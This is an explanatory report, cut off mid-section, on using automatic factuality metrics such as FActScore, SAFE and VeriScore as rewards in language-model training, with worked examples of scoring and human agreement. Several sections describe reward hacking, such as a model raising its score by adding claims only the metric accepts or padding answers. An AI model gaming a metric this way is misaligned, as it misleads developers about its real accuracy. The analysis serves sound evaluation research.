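# Automatic factuality and toxicity metrics as training rewards, and their agreement with human judgment

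## What does it mean to train a model on an automatic score?

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers first train it on a huge body of existing text (pretraining), then adjust it in further rounds so that it answers questions and follows instructions. These later rounds need some signal of which answers are good. People can provide that signal by comparing answers and marking the better one. An automatic metric, which is a program that gives an answer a numerical score, can provide it instead. Many current metrics are themselves built on language models. Developers have written metrics for many qualities of text, including factual accuracy and toxicity.

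### Factuality, faithfulness and toxicity

Factuality is whether what a text says is true, as far as reliable evidence shows. A summary is faithful if it says only what its source document supports, whether or not the document is right. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article which reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but never mentions the year of the election. A summary that adds "2016" is unfaithful to the article, even though the year is correct. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in its source article is faithful but false.

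In practice, the material that summarizers added was seldom as harmless as the year. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. These rates are dated because they describe summarizers from 2020, but the distinction between faithfulness and factuality still matters because researchers use the words inconsistently. For example, *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses "factuality" for agreement with the input documents, which this report calls faithfulness.

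A text is toxic if readers would take it as insulting, hateful or threatening. "Only a moron would vote for her" is toxic but contains almost nothing to fact-check, while a polite paragraph can get every date wrong. Toxicity is judged by how readers react, which varies from reader to reader and can't be looked up in an encyclopedia.

### Why developers want a score

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the exact words that come next in its training text, so it does not reward truth directly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, which is Paris. A model that nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but pretraining penalizes it heavily whenever the training text phrases the answer differently. The penalty is lower for a model that spreads its probability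 over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica.

The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers replace the people with another language model. Either way, each preference reflects the whole answer, so accuracy may have little influence on it. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the standard reward often favors longer and more detailed answers. They took an instruction-following version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and trained it further on preferences for helpfulness alone. Its biographies became about a fifth longer. Correct facts per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but errors rose from 26.8 to 35.0, and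 the factuality score fell from 44.7 to 42.3.

I would not read this as a law of preference training, since the result depends on what one counts.

Errors per answer also rose on two other sets of factual prompts, but on one of them the factuality score increased from 38.6 to 41.6. Longer answers contained more correct facts as well as more errors. All of these counts also come from an automatic metric.

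Rewarding a model for accuracy requires someone or something to check facts, and training needs a great many checks. In one small experiment, Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, which makes 2,960 texts and up to 13,320 pairs to compare. They cite a figure of about nine minutes per biography for professional fact-checkers, so checking every text by hand would take about 444 hours. Human labels also go out of date, because a model writes different answers after each round of training. Methods that score new answers throughout a run would need fact-checkers available the whole time.

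A metric removes this bottleneck by acting as a proxy reward, meaning a score used in training in place of the quality that developers want. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes its automatic fact check as a proxy for true correctness. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, that a reward model's score is at best correlated with how well a model serves its users, and that optimizing the score too hard eventually makes the model less useful. He calls this over-optimization. Metric gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

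### Four ways for a score to enter training

Suppose a model writes four short biographies of Mary Wollstonecraft, and a factuality metric scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. These invented scores help show what each training method does with a score.

| Response | Score | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | imitate | better of the pair | good | +1.34 |
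| B | 0.7 | discard | unused | good | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | discard | unused | bad | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | discard | worse of the pair | bad | −1.34 |

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. The metric is used to choose those examples, so the model trains on response A and the other responses are discarded. Lambert reports that successful versions of this procedure, known as rejection sampling, have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. The model never learns what was wrong with response D, because D is not in the training data.

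**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** does use the bad answer. It trains on preference pairs, two responses to one prompt with one marked as better, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a model can learn from such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

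Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with their probabilities under the starting model. This can happen even if the better response becomes less likely. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often drop, with that of the worse response dropping further.

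Developers still have to decide which responses to pair. Tian and colleagues used every pair with unequal scores, which would give six pairs in the Wollstonecraft example. Chen and colleagues ran DPO for comparison with their own method, and paired the two responses with the widest gap in factuality, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. Without that condition, a model might learn to change the length of its responses instead of their accuracy. In both versions the loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.3 counts the same as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8.

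**Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** labels each response good or bad on its own instead of comparing pairs. Its loss is based on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more keenly than gains. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. A factuality score needs a cut-off to supply these labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, FactAlign, that sets the cut-off at the model's own average score. In the table the average is 0.6, so A and B count as good.

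**Online reinforcement learning** trains a model on responses it has just written. The metric scores them, an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model writes new responses to be scored. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually uses a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, and makes responses that score above the prediction more likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For response A that is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.224, or +1.34. If all four responses had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the metric on that prompt.

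Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO can only select among existing texts when the dataset is fixed, although developers can repeat the process with new samples. PPO and GRPO keep producing new text in response to the score. If the score is too high for some style of writing, a model trained with PPO or GRPO has many more chances to produce that style, which training then reinforces.

The standard restraint is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes

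$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$, where $r$ is the metric's score. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. A large $\beta$ holds the model near its starting point, which limits gaming and improvement alike. The $\beta$ in DPO does a similar job inside the loss, and so does a constant in KTO. None of this makes the metric more accurate. Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty and still stopped training early if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

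### Measuring agreement with people

Whether a score should be used as a training reward depends first on how well it matches human judgment. Researchers report this match in several ways. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which the metric and the human assign the same label.

For scores on a scale, researchers use correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. A metric that always scores 0.1 too high still has a Pearson correlation of 1, so a perfect correlation does not mean that the scores are right. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. Kendall correlation is the number of pairs of responses that the metric and the human put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a metric ranks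 four responses as a human does except for swapping the middle two, Spearman correlation is 0.8 and Kendall correlation is 0.67, because five of the six pairs agree and (5 − 1) / 6 is about 0.67. The same mistake produces different values, which is a reason not to compare a Spearman value in one paper with a Kendall value in another.

Cohen's kappa is for verdicts such as "supported" and "not supported", and corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Take 100 claims that a metric and a human have both checked:

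| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Metric rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 claims, so percentage agreement is 80%. But each accepts 80% of the claims overall. Two raters who accepted claims at that rate at random would both accept 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which already makes 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

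$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A metric that accepted every claim would also agree with the human 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. In the table, the metric accepts 10 of the 20 claims that the human rejects, a false-positive rate of 50%. If the human is right, the metric accepts half of the false claims despite the 80% agreement.

Those ten claims matter most once training starts. If the model learns to avoid the 20 claims that the metric rejects and changes nothing else, the metric accepts everything, and the human accepts 70 of the remaining 80 claims, or 87.5%, up from 80%. If the model instead replaces those 20 claims with more of the kind that only the metric accepts, the metric again accepts everything, but the human accepts only 70 of 100, down from 80%. The score is 100% in both cases, and a kappa of 0.375 measured before training can't be used to predict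 which will happen. Agreement between the metric and people therefore has to be measured separately on ordinary text and on text from a model trained to raise the metric.

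## How does a factuality metric arrive at its score?

To score a summary, a factuality metric checks it against the original document. For an answer to an open question, the metric has to retrieve evidence, usually from Wikipedia or a web search. Some metrics use no evidence and test whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

### Comparing a text with its source

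Metrics for summaries measure faithfulness. Many of them use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral.

Most NLI training data consists of single sentences, and the resulting models do badly with a whole document as the premise. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example in which an NLI model put the probability that a document entailed its summary at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. Their metric, SummaC, compares each summary sentence with each document sentence instead. In the same example, the entailment probabilities are:

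| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, which gives 0.67. Deleting the third summary sentence would raise the score to 0.985. Keeping it and adding a fourth sentence with an entailment probability of 0.99 would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the third sentence would still be unsupported.

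A single high value may be a mistake by the NLI model, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every value in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and turns the counts into a score, using weights learned from 10,000 synthetic examples. Both versions normally give the NLI model one document sentence at a time, which makes it harder to judge a summary sentence that combines information from two of them.

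*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric of the same name that uses one model to write questions and another to answer them. Suppose a summary dates a merger to 2015 and the source dates it to 2016. The first model selects "2015" from the summary and writes a question with that answer, such as "When did the companies merge?" The second model answers it from the source and gets "2016". The question's score is the word overlap between the two answers, which is zero here, and the average over all such questions is the summary's precision. Word overlap is a crude measure because "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" also score zero, although they are the same organization.

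QuestEval then generates questions from the source and estimates whether the summary contains an answer to each. This produces a recall score, which gives the summary credit for answering even if the answer is wrong. Another model weights the questions by importance, and *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains that a summary loses points if it leaves a heavily weighted question unanswered. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A completely faithful summary can therefore score badly because it omits something, so a developer who wants to train for faithfulness alone should use only the precision score.

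Other developers train a model specifically for this check. One such metric, AlignScore, is a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa, according to Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* Its developers trained it on a range of tasks and combined it with a method for splitting texts and aggregating the scores.

*MiniCheck* (2024) presents several small checkers, the best of which has 770 million parameters. Much of their training data is synthetic. In one procedure, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes one document containing all these sentences and others that each omit one. The first document supports the claim, and the others usually do not. To tell them apart, a model must check every fact and combine information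 across sentences.

At test time, MiniCheck scores a whole sentence against each available document, keeps the highest score and accepts the sentence if that score is above 0.5. Not splitting sentences into claims saves a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* notes that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. The disadvantage of keeping only the highest score is that one supporting document is enough, even if another document contradicts the sentence.

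A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model, without specialized training, to rate how consistent a summary is with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace used GPT-4o-mini as such a judge, but warn that it may rely on what it learned in pretraining instead of on the source. It could then accept the correct but unsupported "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, and its score would partly measure factuality rather than consistency with the source.

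### Splitting an answer into claims

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are metrics for open-ended answers, which come without a source document. All three split an answer into claims, retrieve evidence, verify each claim and combine the verdicts. Suppose a model writes this about Mary Wollstonecraft:

> Mary Wollstonecraft was born in London in 1759. She published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1794. The book is like a lantern in a dark room. Her time in Paris cemented her reputation as a radical. Her daughter's novel *Frankenstein* came out in 1818.

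The second sentence gives the wrong date, since the book came out in 1792. The third sentence is a simile that no evidence could confirm or refute. The fourth is hard to check, and the last is true but has little to do with Wollstonecraft.

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduces FActScore, a metric designed for biographies. A language model breaks the whole text into short statements, each with one piece of information, so the lantern also becomes a claim and will probably count against the answer. FActScore also leaves pronouns unresolved. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that FActScore's claims include "His notable film credits include The Game." The pronoun does limited harm when all the evidence is about one person, but "his" is useless in a web search.

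FActScore treats irrelevant facts differently depending on whether people or models do the checking. Human annotators could label a fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. For ChatGPT, Min and colleagues report 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant; the rest were abstentions. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the sum of the three labels, so irrelevant facts lowered the score just as unsupported ones did. The automatic version labels facts only as true or false, so it counts an irrelevant fact as true if Wikipedia supports it.

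The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, adds two steps after the split. A model first rewrites vague references, so that "she" becomes "Mary Wollstonecraft", and then checks whether each claim is relevant. The relevance check might remove the *Frankenstein* claim, but according to Song and colleagues, it also removes claims that are worth verifying. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which uses a modified SAFE, lists the possible labels as supported, irrelevant and unsupported.

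They also found that SAFE splits text too finely. It turned one passage into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. It also kept trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". If such claims count toward the score, a text gains points for statements nobody would doubt.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extraction model works through the answer sentence by sentence, reading up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace "she" with a name as it extracts each claim. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. In text by GPT-4, it found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of nonfiction books and 0.03 in stories.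 Human raters preferred its claims over SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Vague references | leaves them in | rewrites them in a separate step | resolves them during extraction |
| Irrelevant claims | automatic version has no label for them | relevance check can remove them | no relevance check |
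| Unverifiable claims | extracts them | extracts them, may remove them later | does not extract them |

Amatya and colleagues criticize all three metrics for crediting supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. That criticism is hard to reconcile with SAFE's design, which includes a relevance check.

VeriScore should extract four claims from the Wollstonecraft answer, one from each sentence except the one about the lantern. If the extraction model leaves out "in 1794", the false claim becomes true. If it splits the first sentence into "born in London" and "born in 1759", the answer has an extra supported claim although its text is the same.

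### Finding evidence

The evidence a metric uses determines which claims it can mark as supported. FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the copy supplied with FActScore's code is out of date. VeriScore searches Google for each claim and collects the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results, but does not read the full pages.

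Search results can lead the verifier to accept a false claim or reject a true one. An extract about a 1794 reprint of the *Vindication* could make the wrong date look right, while a search about an obscure person may return nothing useful for checking a true claim. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with retrieval from Wikipedia. The number of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with the original SAFE, but the number of unsupported claims had a correlation of only 0.82. The paper describes the effect on its evaluation as very small, but the difference would matter more in a reward that penalizes each unsupported claim.

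### The difference between unsupported and contradicted

The metric then compares each claim with its evidence. FActScore's basic verifier gives a language model the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", then compares the probabilities of the two answers. A stricter version adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is. This version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests.

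VeriScore starts from three possible verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence backs all its parts, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with at least one. It is inconclusive if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts some part, or if different search results disagree about it. Song and colleagues asked annotators to apply these labels to 320 claims:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
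|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, evidence missing | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, evidence conflicts | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore labels every claim that is not supported as "unsupported", including claims the evidence contradicts, because contradictions were rare. Of the 144 claims it would label unsupported, the evidence contradicted only 9. MiniCheck also combines these claims under one label.

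In the Wollstonecraft answer, the publication date is contradicted. The claim about Paris is probably inconclusive, because a search could confirm that she lived there and that she had a reputation as a radical, but is less likely to confirm that living there cemented her reputation. VeriScore gives both claims the same label. Some claims stay unresolved even after a person investigates them. Song and colleagues searched extensively for evidence that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, and found nothing for or against it.

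Wikipedia has gaps too. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts written by Perplexity AI, a system with web search. In 43% of cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In another 23%, the fact was missing from a page that should have mentioned it, such as a film missing from an actor's page. Such an absence is reasonable evidence of an error, but weaker than a contradiction. A model trained to avoid unsupported claims learns to avoid both false statements and true ones that are hard to look up.

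The opposite policy is to penalize only contradictions. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues give a verifier the whole response and eight retrieved passages, without splitting the response into claims. The verifier, the open model Qwen3-32B, returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. The claim about Paris would pass this test, and only the wrong date would make the answer fail. An invented detail that no passage mentions would also pass. Yet the paper defines a response as correct when the evidence supports all the information in it, which is a stricter standard than this test.

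If both verifiers worked perfectly, VeriScore would reject 144 of the 320 claims above, and a test for contradictions would reject 9. The contradiction test would reject 16 if it also rejected claims on which the search results disagree.

### Turning verdicts into a score

With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

FActScore is the average precision of a model's responses, excluding abstentions, so a model isn't penalized for declining to answer or for leaving out information. Min and colleagues give the example of a highly precise biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

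SAFE and VeriScore add a recall score based on $K$, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If no claims are supported, F1@K is 0. Here are three answers with $K = 20$:

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 claims, 9 supported | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 2 claims, 2 supported | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
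| 40 claims, 20 supported | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two-claim answer scores highest on precision, and F1@20 lowers its score for being short. But F1@20 gives the highest score to the third answer, which has 20 unsupported claims. If $K$ were 9, the first answer would score higher than the third, at 0.86 compared with 0.67.

$K$ has no standard value. *HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178. Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims that VeriScore extracted from all the models' responses. This was 32 for one set of factual prompts and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. With either median, a model's score depends partly on how much the other models in the comparison wrote.

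Recall at $K$ also differs from ordinary recall, which is the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that finding every relevant fact for a question is difficult. Recall at $K$ only counts supported claims, so an answer with twenty minor facts about Mary I would get full recall even if it never mentioned that she became queen.

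Two of the four claims in the Wollstonecraft answer are supported, which gives a precision of 0.50 and an F1@20 of 0.17. Readers cannot tell from the score that one of the supported claims is about *Frankenstein*, or that one of the unsupported claims may be true.

### Newer pipelines and verifiers

Checking claims one by one is slow. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate that VeriScore needs 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls for an average response, which takes about 100 seconds. Their alternative runs a search for each sentence of the response before extracting any claims. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters then reads the response and the search results, and lists the claims with their labels in a single pass. Overall, this method is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

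The model learned from VeriScore's output, so it can reproduce VeriScore's mistakes as well as make its own. It gave 66% of claims the same label as VeriScore and 17.6% a different label, and it left out 15%. Rajendhran and colleagues also calculate recall from all claims instead of only the supported ones, so a false claim adds as much to recall as a true one. For the answer with 12 claims and 9 supported, this change raises recall at 20 from 0.45 to 0.60 and F1@20 from 0.56 to 0.67.

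Other recent designs save time by searching less. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident about a claim. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) sets the threshold for such a step at 0.995. If the model is confident but wrong, skipping the search means the claim is never checked against evidence. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single system to carry out the whole process. The system groups related claims, decides which ones need a search, and stores the evidence for reuse.

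The models inside the older pipelines have changed too. Song and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract claims and GPT-4o to verify them, and also fine-tuned smaller open models for both jobs. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in a faster version for training. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* runs four pipelines, including FActScore, on GPT-5.4. VeriScores from two papers can therefore come from different models and different values of $K$, so they are not directly comparable.

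### Scoring without outside evidence

Tian and colleagues also tested a score that needs no retrieval. It relies on the finding that a large language model's confidence in an answer is closely related to the answer's probability of being correct. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from a response and turns each one into a question. The model to be trained, or a similar one, then answers each question 20 times. A claim's score is the share of answers that fall in the largest group of equivalent answers, and the response's score is the average over its claims. If 14 of 20 answers to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are Paris, the claim about his birthplace scores 0.70.

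The question needs to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could get the answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would look like uncertainty about his instrument. "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this ambiguity.

As Tian and colleagues describe the method, the largest group of answers does not have to match the original claim. If a response dates the *Vindication* to 1794 and the model answers "1792" in 18 of 20 attempts, the false claim scores 0.90. The method also does not detect errors that a model has learned thoroughly. A model that gives the same wrong date in all 20 attempts scores 1.

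## How closely do factuality metrics agree with human judges?

To find out whether a metric measures factuality, researchers ask people to label some of the same text and then compare the results. For single claims, they can count how often the metric and a person give the same label. For whole responses, they can compare the metric's score for each response with the human score. For models, they can average the scores over many responses and check whether the metric and people rank the models in the same order. Good agreement at one level does not guarantee good agreement at the others.

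### Why the level matters

To test FActScore, Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check every fact in biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI had written the biographies. The researchers then compared several automatic versions of the metric with the freelancers' labels and recommended two: the basic verifier running on ChatGPT, and the stricter one, which adds a word-by-word test, running on a small Llama model.

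In the table, F1 measures how well each version finds unsupported facts. It is the harmonic mean of the percentage of rejected facts that are unsupported and the percentage of unsupported facts that are rejected.

| Biographies by | Human score | ChatGPT version: score | ChatGPT version: F1 | Llama version: score | Llama version: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 | 87.5 | 41.1 | 83.2 |
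| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| Perplexity AI | 71.5 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 53.3 |

The ChatGPT version judges individual facts more accurately than the Llama version in every row, but its scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are 5.1 and 6.8 points too high because most of its mistakes are accepting unsupported facts. The Llama version makes mistakes in both directions, and they nearly cancel out for those two systems.

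Suppose that 60 of 100 facts are supported. A verifier that accepts 10 unsupported facts and makes no other mistake is right about 90 facts, but its score is 70%. Another verifier accepts 15 unsupported facts and rejects 15 supported ones. It is right about only 70 facts, but its score is 60%, so the worse verifier would look perfect if we only compared its score with the true percentage.

Error rates can also rise when a metric combines its judgments of individual claims into one verdict on the whole response. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, and a response fails if any claim is rejected. A biography with 30 claims, all true, would then fail 79% of the time.

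Both recommended versions rank the three systems in the same order as the human annotators. This is an easy test, since the human scores are at least 13 points apart and three systems have only six possible orders. The Llama version also shrinks the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity AI from 13.2 points in the human scores to 2.9. Min and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the two versions over 13 sources of biographies, but people did not label those texts, so the correlation only measures how closely the two metrics agree with each other.

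The paper reports an error rate below 2% for the metric, but only when the Llama version is used for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and the ChatGPT version for Perplexity AI. With one version for all three systems, the largest error is 6.8 or 9.9 points, depending on the version. A developer needs human labels to know which version suits a model, and that version may no longer suit the model once training changes it.

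### What each training method needs

Correlations over many different prompts can also be misleading. ChatGPT's human-labelled score falls from 80% for the people mentioned most often in pretraining data to 16% for those mentioned least. If a program scored each biography only by how famous its subject is, its scores would therefore correlate with human scores. But the program would be useless in GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, because every biography of Mary Wollstonecraft would get the same score.

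| Use of the metric | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best of several answers | which answer to a prompt is the most accurate |
| DPO | which of two answers to a prompt is more accurate |
| KTO | whether an answer is above the cut-off |
| GRPO | how far apart several answers to a prompt are |
| A reward or penalty for each claim | whether each claim is supported |
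| Comparing finished models | which model is more accurate on average |

Only the last use depends on the order of systems. A metric that overrates every answer by 10 points does no harm in DPO or GRPO, because the extra points cancel out. In KTO, it would label some bad answers as good if the cut-off were fixed, but not if the cut-off were the model's own average score.

Small random errors are a bigger problem for GRPO. Suppose four biographies are equally accurate but the metric scores them 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the first an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41. These are larger than the ±1.34 for the biographies scored 0.9 and 0.3 in the earlier example, even though the differences here are only noise. DPO can avoid this by pairing only answers whose scores are far apart.

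The most relevant evidence for training would therefore compare a metric's scores with human judgments of several answers from one model to the same prompt, but most validation studies don't make this comparison.

### Early tests on summaries

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected human judgments of 2,250 news summaries. These covered 250 articles from the CNN/DM collection, each summarized by five systems, and 250 from XSum, each summarized by four. Three crowd workers judged every summary sentence against the article, and the average of their judgments gave each summary a score from 0 to 1. The score measures faithfulness to the article, although the paper calls it factuality.

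Pagnoni and colleagues plotted the scores of FEQA, a metric based on question answering, against the human scores. The line through all the summaries had a clear slope, but the lines through each system's summaries were almost flat. FEQA's scores apparently reflected differences in quality between systems, but not between summaries by the same system. The study therefore reports partial correlations, which control for differences between systems and between the two collections.

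| Metric | Pearson, all summaries | Spearman, all summaries | Pearson, CNN/DM | Pearson, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

BERTScore compares words in the summary and the article by their meaning in context, and FactCC uses entailment. ROUGE-1 counts only the words that the summary shares with a reference summary, yet its Pearson correlation was close to FactCC's. The highest Pearson correlation, 0.27, accounts for about 7% of the variation in human scores that remains after the correction.

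On CNN/DM, the entailment metrics did better on summaries from older systems than on those from pretrained models. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest this is because the artificial errors used to train these metrics are more like the older systems' mistakes. If so, a metric can lose accuracy because models start making different mistakes.

Large language models did not do better at first. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 to rate the FRANK summaries for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The partial Pearson correlations with the overall human judgment were 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for PaLM-2. Having the models write and answer questions about each summary, as QuestEval does, worked no better.

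Fu and colleagues found two exceptions. GPT-3.5's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with human labels for wrong predicates, such as "rejected" for "approved", and 0.37 for wrong circumstances, such as dates and places. But the Pearson correlations for the same errors were 0.02 and 0.03, and the Spearman correlation for wrong references, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to, was −0.27. Such inconsistent results are little evidence that GPT-3.5 can detect these errors.

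These ratings all come from one prompt, which did best of several the researchers tried on a small set of samples. It told the models not to explain their answers and gave only one example, a faithful summary rated 5, so the models never saw a low-rated, unfaithful summary. Fu and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues (2023) had more encouraging results, but on other datasets and with ordinary rather than partial correlations. The near-zero correlations are best read as a warning about that prompt and those models, and as a reason to remove differences between systems before trusting a high correlation.

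### Early tests on open-ended text

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) reported much higher correlations for text that continues a given prompt. One metric is the share of names in the text that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The other uses an entailment model to test whether Wikipedia sentences support the text. To validate the metrics, two crowd workers and one of the paper's authors checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia.

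| Human standard | Correlation with entailment | Correlation with name errors |
|---|---|---|
| The author alone | 0.81 | −0.77 |
| Majority of all three annotators | 0.47 | −0.46 |

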